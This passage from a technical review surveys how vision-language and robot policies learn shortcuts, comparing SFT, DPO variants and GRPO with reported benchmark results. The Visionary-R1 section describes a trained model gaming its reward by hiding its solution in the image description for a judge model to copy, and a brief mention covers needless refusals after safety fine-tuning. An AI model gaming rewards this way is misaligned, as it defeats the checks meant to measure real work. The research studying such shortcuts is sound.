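In the main experiment, each of two LIBERO tasks had its own camera viewpoint during training, and the researchers swapped the viewpoints for testing. They counted a shortcut when the robot went for the task that matched the viewpoint:

| | Success after the swap | Shortcut rate after the swap | Success with familiar viewpoints |
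|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |

In training, the viewpoint fully determined the instruction, so the bound was zero and the action loss did not favor relying on one over the other. Yet π0 almost always followed the viewpoint, while the much smaller SmolVLA never did. Whether a model learns this shortcut therefore depends on its architecture and earlier training as well as on the data. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in only two of three runs.

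Scrubbing doesn't erase the cue, since a classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features. Gerigk and colleagues think the visual features keep changing during training, which makes the instruction the more stable signal. Penalising attention to the image worked much less well, and π0 still took the shortcut 68% of the time.

The method needs a task label for every demonstration and has so far been tested on only two tasks at a time. Gerigk and colleagues also chose $w$ for each model partly by its success after the swap, but a developer who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't choose it that way. If the objects reveal the task, scrubbing might also disturb the features the robot needs for grasping them.

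### When the instruction becomes the shortcut

A policy can respond to its instruction and still ignore where the requested object is. If the butter always lies in the same place during training, the word "butter" is enough to predict where to reach, so ignoring the butter's position in the image barely raises the training loss.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs on LIBERO-PRO, which alters LIBERO's scenes or instructions after training. When the requested object swapped places with another, five of the VLAs closed the gripper almost exclusively at the object's old location, while π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object, three VLAs still went to the location from the original task, so they were following the scene. π0, the related π0-FAST and usually π0.5 did respond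 to the new instruction, but by recalling where the named object had been in training and going there.

π0.5 seems to locate the moved object anyway, since attention from the object's name shifts to its new position. To find out why the arm doesn't follow, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the action. Under a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. When they stopped the image tokens from using the instruction, this fell to 0. When they stopped the action tokens from using it directly, it rose to 64. So one route helps π0.5 find the object, and the other pulls the arm towards the old location. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route left 199 successful reaches out of 200, which explains why ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict.

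They turned this into a correction that needs no training. At each step of generating a movement, they measure how much each route changes the model's predicted velocity, then amplify the effect of the route through the image and subtract the effect of the direct route. On LIBERO-PRO's Object tasks with moved objects, π0.5's success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the original LIBERO tasks, it fell from 96.7% to 95.2%.

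Strengthening the influence of the whole instruction can make a policy worse at following it. One existing method amplifies the difference between predictions made with and without the instruction. When a can of soup was moved and butter put in its place, π0.5 reached the soup in 5 of 50 attempts with this method, down from 21 without it, and mostly grasped the butter.

LangForce may have a similar weakness. In the LIBERO-PRO tests by Xu and colleagues, it did much better than π0.5 when the instruction changed but worse when objects moved. These are averages over four groups of tasks:

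| | Success, changed instruction | Success, moved objects |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1% | 21% |
| LangForce | 21% | 7% |
| APT | 28% | 27% |

Zhang and colleagues' own tests on three of the four groups are less favourable to APT. With moved objects, APT succeeded 18.8% of the time, compared with 31.7% for π0.5. With changed instructions, the two were nearly equal, at 30.9% and 29.6%. The two papers' success rates for π0.5 with changed instructions differ by almost 30 points, more than the difference between any two methods in the table. Until this is resolved, comparisons within one paper are safer than those across papers, and APT's advantage over π0.5 remains uncertain.

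## Training against rejected answers and images

SFT only gives the model examples of what to say. Raising the probability of "green" leaves less probability for other answers, but nothing in the data marks "yellow" as the mistake to avoid. Preference training adds this information by pairing each preferred answer with a rejected one, and a developer can choose a rejected answer that a shortcut would produce. This only helps if the model needs the image to tell which answer is correct.

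### A preference pair under DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually starts from a model that has been through SFT, which also serves as the reference model. Its loss uses the gain in an answer's log-probability over that reference:

$$G(y, v) = \ln \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v)}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $v$ the image and $y$ an answer. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

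$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G(y_w, v) - G(y_l, v)\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model has to move from the reference to bring the loss down. A common value is 0.1.

Take a photograph of a green banana, with "The banana is green" as the preferred answer and "The banana is yellow" as the rejected one. The table compares the reference model with two possible results of training:

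| | Reference model | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the preferred answer | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the rejected answer | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Gain of the preferred answer | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Gain of the rejected answer | 0 | −1.39 | −3.69 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.595 | 0.555 |

The second result has the lower loss, although the correct answer is half as likely as before. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two gains, so both answers can lose probability to answers outside the pair.

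### How wording can decide the preference

Suppose the preferred answers in a dataset are better written than the rejected ones. The model can then lower the loss by favouring the better style, whatever the image shows. To see this, let training multiply the probability of each answer by a factor $f(x, y)$ that depends only on the text:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, v) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v)\; f(x, y)}{Z(x, v)}$$

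$Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. It is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ln f(x, y_w) - \ln f(x, y_l)\,]\big)$$

The image no longer appears. If the answers are 100 tokens long, a stylistic advantage of 0.3 nats per token adds up to 30 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss then falls to 0.05, which leaves very little to train the model to use the image.

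The DPO loss is the cross-entropy for guessing which of two answers is preferred, so a result similar to the earlier one for SFT holds. Ignoring the image raises the loss only by as much as the image improves that guess once the question and both answers are known.

A model that learned only the factor $f$ would still use the image as much as the reference model does, because it would have the same odds between two answers in the same style. But it would have learned nothing about images from the preference pairs.

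Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this problem in *MDPO*. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small VLM, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, a hallucination benchmark, and if anything the one trained without images did slightly better. Using more pairs didn't improve ordinary DPO's results either.

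However, ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of six, and MMHalBench has just 96 questions. The experiment therefore shows that the images contributed little to an already small gain.

### Keeping the answer and changing the image

mDPO, the method Wang and colleagues propose, keeps the DPO loss and adds a comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes:

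$$L_{\text{image}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G(y_w, v) - G(y_w, v')\,]\big)$$

The rejected image $v'$ is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. If training makes the answer more likely by the same amount with both images, the gains cancel and this loss stays at $\ln 2$, so the model can reduce the loss only by making the answer depend on the image.

mDPO also adds an anchor, $-\ln \sigma(\beta\, G(y_w, v))$, which falls only when the preferred answer becomes more likely. This discourages the second result in the banana table. For Bunny, the two additions had these effects:

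| | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.11 | 0.58 | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 0.56 | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 0.53 | 40.3% |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 0.48 | 34.3% |
| mDPO (both) | 2.96 | 0.42 | 27.0% |

The image comparison helped more than the anchor, as expected from the argument about wording. About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHalBench came from questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. The model's descriptions also became less complete, covering 67.4% of the annotated objects on another benchmark, AMBER, compared with 74.1% after DPO.

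With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the improvement was smaller. Its hallucination rate on MMHalBench was 0.57 before preference training, 0.65 after DPO and 0.54 after mDPO.

### Small edits in both directions

A tiny crop is easy to recognise, so a model could learn to lower the probability of any answer when the image looks unnatural, without checking whether the image supports the answer. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to mDPO and to methods that add noise to the image. Its method, S-VCO, uses pairs of images that differ in one meaningful detail, such as a dog instead of a cat, and each image has its own correct answer.

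For an answer $y$ that matches image $v$ and contradicts image $v'$, S-VCO makes two comparisons with the gain when there is no image, $G(y, \varnothing)$:

$$L_{\text{attend}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta_1[\,G(y, v) - G(y, \varnothing)\,]\big)$$

$$L_{\text{reject}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta_2[\,G(y, \varnothing) - G(y, v')\,]\big)$$

The first term rewards the model for making the answer more likely with the matching image than with no image. The model could satisfy this term alone by making the answer less likely without an image, but the second term counteracts this. S-VCO then swaps the roles, so that the second image is the correct match for its own answer. A rule such as "distrust edited images" would therefore fail in half of the comparisons.

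Wu and colleagues assembled about 11,000 such pairs from existing collections, with changes to an object, an attribute, a count or a position. They kept pairs that a vision encoder of the kind VLMs use represents as similar but that a second, vision-only model can separate. A language model then rewrote the captions as answers to a shared question. The table shows the average relative change across nine measures for LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B:

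| Training | Ordinary preference data | Edited image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on both images of each pair | not tested | −2.0% |
| DPO | −0.1% | +4.7% |
| mDPO | +1.9% | +4.7% |
| S-VCO, one direction only | not tested | +6.0% |
| S-VCO | not tested | +8.6% |

The choice of data matters about as much as the choice of loss, since training on the edited pairs improved ordinary DPO by 4.7%. S-VCO scored 2.6 points higher with both directions than with one, which supports the argument for symmetry, though scores might vary by a point or two between training runs.

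Hallucination counts heavily in the average because two of the nine measures come from MMHalBench, where the hallucination rate fell from 46% to 35%. Gains on tests of visual detail were smaller. For example, the CVBench score rose from 67.6% to 71.0%. On ScienceQA, where the images matter little, accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

Wu and colleagues also report that an untrained VLM, tested on 1,000 captions, predicted them best with no image and worst with the matching image. They interpret this as neglect of the image, but a model that ignored images would predict captions equally well with or without one. The images did affect the model's predictions, without improving them.

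### Corrupted images

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, ViLP, and a training method, Image-DPO. ViLP has 300 questions, each with three generated images. One image matches the answer most people would guess, and the other two show something unusual, such as a ring-shaped football, that requires a different answer. In the main setting, each question begins with a fact that points towards the usual answer. Without images, GPT-4o gave the usual answer to 92% of the questions and never gave the unusual ones. With images, it answered 66% of the unusual cases correctly, while people scored 98%.

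Image-DPO keeps the question and answer fixed, as mDPO's image comparison does, but creates the rejected image by blurring, pixelating or editing the original. The VLM being trained writes the questions and answers for the images, some of which come from existing datasets and some from image generators. The published loss compares the probability ratios directly, whereas DPO compares their logarithms. The missing logarithms may be a misprint, because the paper derives the method from DPO.

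Image-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the unusual cases from 29.7% to 34.2%. Ordinary DPO on answers to the same generated questions reached 31.3%, and adding corrupted images to that training gave 31.0%, so adding them wasn't enough to match Image-DPO. But the difference between Image-DPO and ordinary DPO is only 17 of the 600 unusual cases, which could be chance.

The largest improvement, from 8.7% to 20.8% for Cambrian-8B, is hard to interpret. That model failed to give a one-word answer 62% of the time, and Luo and colleagues estimate that its accuracy would have been about 48% if they had accepted longer answers. Much of the improvement could therefore come from following the required format more often.

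Training against blurred images can also discourage a sensible use of the prior. Image-DPO would lower the probability of "yellow" on the blurred copy of a yellow banana, although "yellow" is still the best answer. Training against an edited image that shows a green banana avoids this problem, because "yellow" is wrong for that image.

### Negatives from the model's own mistakes

The rejected answers in a fixed dataset may not be mistakes that the current model would make. OViP, the method of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OViP*, therefore creates its pairs during training:

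1. The current model writes 16 answers to a question about an image.
2. A language model scores each one against a reference answer.
3. OViP selects a good and a bad answer whose scores are far apart.
4. A language model describes a scene in which the bad answer would be true, and an image generator draws it.
5. The model trains on the two answers with DPO, and on the two images with a one-sided version of the S-VCO loss.

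For instance, if a photograph shows no bats but the model's answer describes two, the generated image would show two bats. The training then makes "There are no bats", the correct answer for the photograph, less likely for the generated image.

Liu and colleagues compared OViP with SFT and other methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| | Responses with a hallucinated object | Share of objects mentioned | MMHalBench score | Total change on four general benchmarks |
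|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.4% | 50.0% | 1.90 | |
| SFT | 20.6% | 50.6% | 2.52 | −8.07 points |
| DPO | 26.6% | 48.9% | 2.35 | −3.86 points |
| mDPO | 25.5% | 48.6% | 2.55 | −3.05 points |
| OViP | 33.2% | 51.1% | 2.52 | +0.88 points |

SFT has the best result in the first column, but a model can avoid hallucinated objects by giving less detailed answers. On the same benchmark, SFT lowered a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.4 to 70.3, while OViP raised it to 73.5. OViP's clearest advantage is that it reduced hallucination without harming general performance.

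Generating the images during training contributed only part of this improvement. On an index that combines five hallucination benchmarks, OViP scored 10.9 with images generated during training, 9.8 with random crops and 9.2 with images generated in advance. Sampling the answers during training seems to matter more, since it raised the index by at least four points for both DPO and OViP.

Two of OViP's ablations conflict with the earlier papers. Adding mDPO's anchor consistently increased hallucination and lowered general performance. A symmetrical image loss also did worse than the one-sided version, perhaps because the generated images don't always show what the wrong answer describes. In that case, swapping the roles would train the model to give wrong answers. This problem is less common in S-VCO's filtered pairs, so a symmetrical loss probably requires accurate images.

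### Lowering the answer's text-only likelihood

Chen and Li avoid rejected images altogether. Their Language Bias Penalty (LBP) adds a term to preference training that falls as an answer becomes less likely without the image:

$$L_{\text{LBP}} = -\ln \sigma\big(-\beta\, G(y, \varnothing)\big)$$

Language Bias Regularization, their method for SFT, keeps the text-only probability near the reference model's, while LBP pushes it below. LBP's push weakens as that probability falls. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push is at half its maximum strength when the gain is zero and at less than 1% when the gain is −50 nats.

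Their baseline combines DPO with the same anchor as mDPO. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, LBP lowered the hallucination rate on MMHalBench from 0.54 for that baseline to 0.43. The benefit depended on the training data:

| Model and preference data | DPO | DPO with anchor (baseline) | Baseline with LBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 5,700 pairs from RLHF-V | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, 5,700 pairs from RLHF-V | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
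| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 1,000 pairs from VLFeedback | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The drop from 0.54 to 0.43 is about ten responses out of 96, or roughly one and a half standard errors if the two sets of responses are independent. LBP does better in all four comparisons, which makes a real effect more plausible, but with 10,000 VLFeedback pairs the difference is only one response.

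Human annotators also found fewer errors in detailed descriptions from the model trained with LBP. Ordinary DPO reduced the number of invented objects but increased almost every other kind of error, such as wrong attributes and relations. Chen and Li take this as a sign that the model trained with DPO copied the wording of the preference data without learning to check it against the image.

LBP may also allow a shortcut, because a model can easily detect that an image is missing. It could reduce the penalty by answering strangely when there is no image, without learning to use images better. The MMHalBench results suggest that training did more than this, because that benchmark supplies the images. Measuring how the answers change when the image changes would test more directly whether the model uses images better.

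Preference training seems to have reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's general abilities, both with and without LBP. On GQA, a test about the contents of scenes, the model scored 62.0 after instruction tuning, 57.6 after preference training without LBP, and 57.3 with LBP. On the broader MME benchmark, its score fell from 1490 to 1126 without LBP and 1117 with it. Chen and Li report that LBP preserves general abilities, which is true compared with their baseline but not with the instruction-tuned model.

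### Image-free answers as negatives

The answer a model gives without an image seems an obvious choice for the rejected answer, since it reflects the model's prior. *BTS* (Shin, 2026) tested this with Prior-Aware Preference Optimization. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 3,000 questions without their images. Shin discarded invalid answers and those that matched or contained the correct one, which left 2,347 pairs, each with a correct answer and a wrong one given without the image. The DPO loss also gave extra weight to words that seemed to come from the model's prior.

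Accuracy fell on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in an image. The benchmark has three sets of questions, which differ in how it chooses the absent objects:

| Absent objects | Before | After | Objects missed, before | Objects missed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.17% | 87.00% | 251 | 276 |
| Common | 86.29% | 84.92% | 251 | 276 |
| Likely in such a scene | 83.58% | 83.13% | 253 | 276 |

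The first two drops were statistically significant and the third wasn't. Hallucination in captions didn't change significantly. The extra weights had no measurable effect, but they averaged only 1.03, so the method was almost the same as DPO with image-free negatives.

The rejected answer is always the one the model would give without seeing the image, so the model can likely lower the loss just by avoiding its usual answers. Adding pairs in which the usual answer is preferred would remove this pattern, which a blind filter can also create in SFT data.

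Shin didn't test this explanation, and the experiment used one model with a single run for each weighting. The result is a reason for caution about choosing negatives this way more than evidence against rejected answers in general. Shin also used the same image-free predictions without any training, by subtracting their influence as the model answered. Accuracy rose by 0.25 to 0.92 points on the three sets, but only the largest gain remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

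### When correct demonstrations are enough

Rejected examples don't always add much. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, studied code completion, in which a model fills a gap in a program. Small models often invent methods, arguments or imports that don't exist in the project. The researchers took real code from eight programming languages and had three stronger models write plausible but wrong versions of the missing part. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder on about 100,000 examples in three ways:

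- SFT used only the correct completions.
- DPO used the correct and wrong completions as pairs.
- ORPO used the same pairs, but combined ordinary SFT with a term that favours the correct completion over the wrong one.

On Delulu, a benchmark for this kind of hallucination, the share of completions that exactly matched the original code was:

| | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model | 45.9% | 58.7% | 13.3% | 59.7% |
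| 7-billion-parameter model | 42.9% | 61.7% | 24.2% | 62.4% |

Training against wrong completions with ORPO improved on SFT by at most one point. The SFT data selection was careful but simple, limiting how many examples came from each language, error type and code repository. The main run didn't select examples by how convincing the wrong completions were.

Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to completions that continue past the end of the gap. That can't explain most of the failure on Delulu, because cutting the 7B model's output to the right number of lines raised its score only to 25.8%. DPO may also have made the correct completions less likely, as in the second result for the banana pair. The two completions usually differ in a single name or argument, so lowering the probability of the wrong one can easily lower that of the right one too, which ORPO's SFT term guards against.

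SFT did much worse in the S-VCO experiment, where it lowered the average score. Differences between the tasks could explain this. The code model needed, in part, to learn where to stop, which correct examples teach directly. Cutting the untrained 7B model's output to the right length raised its score from 42.9% to 48.8%, almost a third of the gain from SFT. LLaVA-Next-Interleave had already learned how to answer questions, so more correct answers may have taught it little except the style of the new data.

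*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, a study from Scale AI (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), compared SFT, DPO and KTO on text-only models and found that none was consistently best when the training data contained a misleading regularity. KTO learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad. The researchers trained three Llama models on nine datasets in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained the regularity, for 162 trained models in all. In one dataset, only the preferred answers contained an irrelevant date. In another, the correct answers to arithmetic problems all lay between 1 and 5.

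DPO and KTO were more accurate than SFT in mathematics, but SFT was generally more accurate on questions about a document, often scoring 40% to 48% while the other two scored 30% to 34%. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that training on pairs may make a model exaggerate any wording that separates good answers from bad ones, while learning the whole answer helps SFT use the document. The dates fit this explanation, since a preference method can reduce its loss just by adding a date.

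However, higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more resistance to the regularity. A better test is how far accuracy falls when the share of affected examples rises from 10% to 90%. In many settings accuracy hardly changed, and in some it rose. On the document questions, SFT had higher accuracy but also sharper drops. The study is better evidence of which method suits each task than of which one avoids shortcuts.

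*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that safety fine-tuning with SFT tied a VLM's refusals to particular words in the request. It also found that unlearning objectives, which aim to remove harmful knowledge without teaching a set refusal, weakened this link and reduced needless refusals.

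## Reinforcement learning and its own shortcuts

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. This teaches the model which of its own mistakes to avoid, without the prepared rejected answers that DPO usually requires. But if the reward checks only the final answer, a shortcut that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as careful use of the image.

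### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to one question from the current model.
2. Score each answer, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
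4. Make every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage, and less likely in those with a negative one.

Suppose the photograph shows a yellow banana and the model writes these four answers. The mean score is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation:

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peel in the photograph is yellow, so yellow | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bananas are usually yellow, so yellow | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
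| The peel looks green, so green | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| The peel looks brown, so brown | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

For a group of $G$ answers $o_i$ with advantages $A_i$, the update increases

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled the answer. Clipping limits how far one update can move that ratio and still improve the objective, and the KL penalty keeps the model near the reference model.

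SFT would only raise the probability of a demonstrated "yellow". GRPO also lowers the probability of "green" and "brown", which the model itself produced. But GRPO reinforces the second answer as strongly as the first, although the second ignores the photograph. As with the loss gap in SFT, ignoring the image lowers the highest attainable average reward only by the accuracy that the image adds, which is five percentage points if 95% of the bananas are yellow.

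GRPO also provides no signal about correctness when every answer in a group gets the same score, because all the advantages are zero. If a model answers "yellow" 95% of the time regardless of the photograph, all four answers in a group about a green banana will be wrong 81% of the time. Cross-entropy, by contrast, produces its largest gradients on these photographs. GRPO is therefore slow to correct a shortcut that the model already takes almost every time.

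### Whether RL generalises where SFT memorises

RL nevertheless has a reputation for generalising better than SFT. It comes largely from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), who compared the two in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a sum equal to 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10, and in testing they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and testing used "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the new rule. Other tests kept the rules and changed what the model saw:

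| Change in testing | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards shown in an image | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words, scenes given as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, scenes shown in images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Colour of the card suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

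Every score fell with SFT and rose with RL. But the RL runs started from a model that had already had some SFT. They used PPO, an older method than GRPO, and let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. In the text version of the card game, RL improved accuracy under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one. RL also failed to fix a model that SFT had overtrained.

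Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of SFT's failure to a shortcut in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. A model can ignore a rule at no cost if every training prompt states the same one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with the moves always named "up", "down", "left" and "right". For one test, they told the model to answer with numbers but scored it on the original words. A model that ignored the instruction would do well on this test:

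| Training | Original words | Numbers | Larger grid, two boxes | Told to use numbers, scored on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT on answers, varied names for the moves | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT on reasoning and answers, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

The 93% is direct evidence that the model still knew how to solve the puzzles and was ignoring the instruction. Varying the names made the instruction necessary without a change to the loss function. But this explanation doesn't fit every case. In the card game, Llama-3.1-8B also followed the old rule, but Qwen2.5-7B scored only 1% on the equivalent test. The results also don't establish that SFT can replace RL, because the demonstrations of reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same task.

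Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that RL has the advantage because it learns mostly from questions of medium difficulty. GRPO learns little when all attempts at a question get the same score, as happens when the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong. They sorted training examples by whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B got all, some or none of eight attempts right, then ran SFT on each set. Training on the hardest photographs raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 78.3% to 85.3%, but lowered it on artistic pictures of the same objects from 57.3% to 43.3%. Training on medium ones raised both, to 85.5% and 58.7%. Hard examples did much less harm when the task was to locate objects. They report that SFT without the hard examples generalised better than RL.

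Using this filter to correct a shortcut would be risky. The model that says "yellow" 95% of the time would fail all eight attempts on two thirds of the green bananas, so the filter would delete most of the examples that contradict the shortcut.

The amount of data matters too. RL typically trains on several answers to each question, while SFT often trains on only one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained text-only Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. When SFT received as many answers as RL, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it generalised about as well. It did better than RL when 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model, so the best SFT run again depended on RL being done first.

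Some of the gap that Hou and colleagues began with may also reflect answer format. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions mostly have ten options, the RL model scored 45.7%, while the SFT model trained on one answer per question from the larger model scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model was probably failing to give answers in a format that could be scored.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning demonstrations, which are now common. The newer results make it doubtful that SFT memorises because of its loss alone. They don't show that SFT or reinforcement learning makes a VLM use its image, since most of the studies measure accuracy on new tasks without withholding or editing the evidence.

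### Why reasoning improves more than perception

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated perception from reasoning in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*. They gave two-billion-parameter VLMs pictures of Sudoku puzzles and graph-colouring problems. The models had to write out what each picture showed, then solve the problem. To measure reasoning alone, the researchers replaced the models' transcriptions with correct ones.

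SFT improved reasoning far more than perception. On Sudoku, Qwen3-VL-2B gained 43.6 points in reasoning and 9.8 in perception. The transcription made up only 2.5% of the tokens in the demonstrations, so it had little influence on the average loss. Balancing transcription and reasoning by gradient size raised the share of puzzles solved from 6.4% to 22.0%.

RL had the same imbalance for a different reason. A perfect transcription earns nothing if the solution is wrong, so the reward says little about how well the model saw. Its correlation with correct reasoning was between 0.65 and 1.00, but with correct perception only between 0.34 and 0.43. Giving the transcription more weight in the GRPO objective made results worse. Rewarding a correct transcription separately worked better in three of four settings:

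| Puzzles solved | Answer reward only | Perception reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, Qwen | 18.8% | 22.4% |
| Graph colouring, InternVL | 20.6% | 22.6% |
| Sudoku, Qwen | 50.6% | 56.6% |
| Sudoku, InternVL | 40.2% | 38.6% |

With 500 test puzzles per task, most of these differences could be due to chance. The correlations are stronger evidence for the explanation. Nobody can solve these puzzles from the question text alone, so the study is more about models misreading images than ignoring them. When the text does reveal the answer, the reward should be an even weaker measure of perception.

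### Drawings that the solution doesn't use

A model may also ignore evidence that it has produced itself. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to draw figures while solving geometry problems. The model writes some reasoning, then code that draws a figure, then more reasoning. SFT on solutions with drawings did worse than SFT on text alone, and RL reversed the order:

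| Accuracy | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 68.1% | 71.2% |
| With drawings | 62.5% | 74.8% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that SFT taught the model to imitate the alternation between text and drawing without making the solution depend on the figure. Their RL reward is based on the answer and on whether the drawing satisfies the problem's geometric conditions, is readable according to another model, and contains the objects mentioned in the reasoning.

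The reward mattered more than the switch to RL. When the reward checked only that the drawing code ran, accuracy reached just 64.3%. Leaving out any one of the three checks gave about 66%. This is good evidence that the combined reward helped, but the model might draw better without using the drawing to answer. Changing a finished drawing and seeing whether the answer changes would test that directly.

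### Visionary-R1

Xia, Zang and colleagues reported the problem in ordinary visual questions in *Visionary-R1* (May 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO to reason before answering. On easy training questions, the model learned to write short, uninformative reasoning that made little use of the image, and then did badly on harder questions.

Their correction makes the model write a description of the image first, then its reasoning, then the answer. The total reward is

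$$R = r_a + r_f + 0.1\,r_c$$

The first term is 1 if the answer is correct, and the second is 1 if the response follows the format. For the third, $r_c$, the language-model part of the VLM receives the question and the description without the image, and $r_c$ is 1 if it answers correctly. A chart description that leaves out the numbers would usually fail this test.

All three trained models below used the same 272,600 questions and answers, with no demonstrations of reasoning:

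| | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| SFT | 54.6 | 7.0 | 61.9 | 80.7 |
| GRPO | 61.8 | 20.3 | 54.3 | 78.6 |
| Visionary-R1 | 69.4 | 24.7 | 66.5 | 84.1 |

In smaller experiments, requiring a description accounted for most of the improvement over GRPO, and rewarding it added about two points per benchmark. After training on charts, for example, the MathVista score was 59.0 with GRPO alone, 62.6 when a description was required, and 64.6 when it was also rewarded.

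The reward also created a new shortcut, because the model being trained could put its solution in the description for the language model to copy. Xia and colleagues therefore told the language model to reject any description that contained reasoning or conclusions. With a low KL penalty of 0.008, the model being trained still put a short chain of reasoning where the description belonged and left the reasoning section empty. With the usual penalty of 0.04, training collapsed into long, meaningless text. Gradually lowering the penalty from 0.04 to zero avoided both failures.

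A second weakness follows from the definition of $r_c$. If the language model can guess the answer from the question alone, it doesn't need the description. Suppose the image shows a yellow banana and the question asks what color the banana is. The language model would probably answer "yellow" even if the description said only "a piece of fruit on a table", and that description would earn full reward. The reward is therefore weakest on the questions that invite a semantic shortcut. Giving the reward only when the language model fails without the description would fix this.

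Wu and colleagues tested a similar reward, in which the model has to solve the puzzle from its own transcription. With a single attempt, the reward's correlation with correct perception was only 0.32 to 0.47, about the same as for the ordinary answer reward. With four attempts, it rose to between 0.66 and 0.71. A description reward is probably more reliable if the developer can run several attempts.

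### Perception-Aware Policy Optimization

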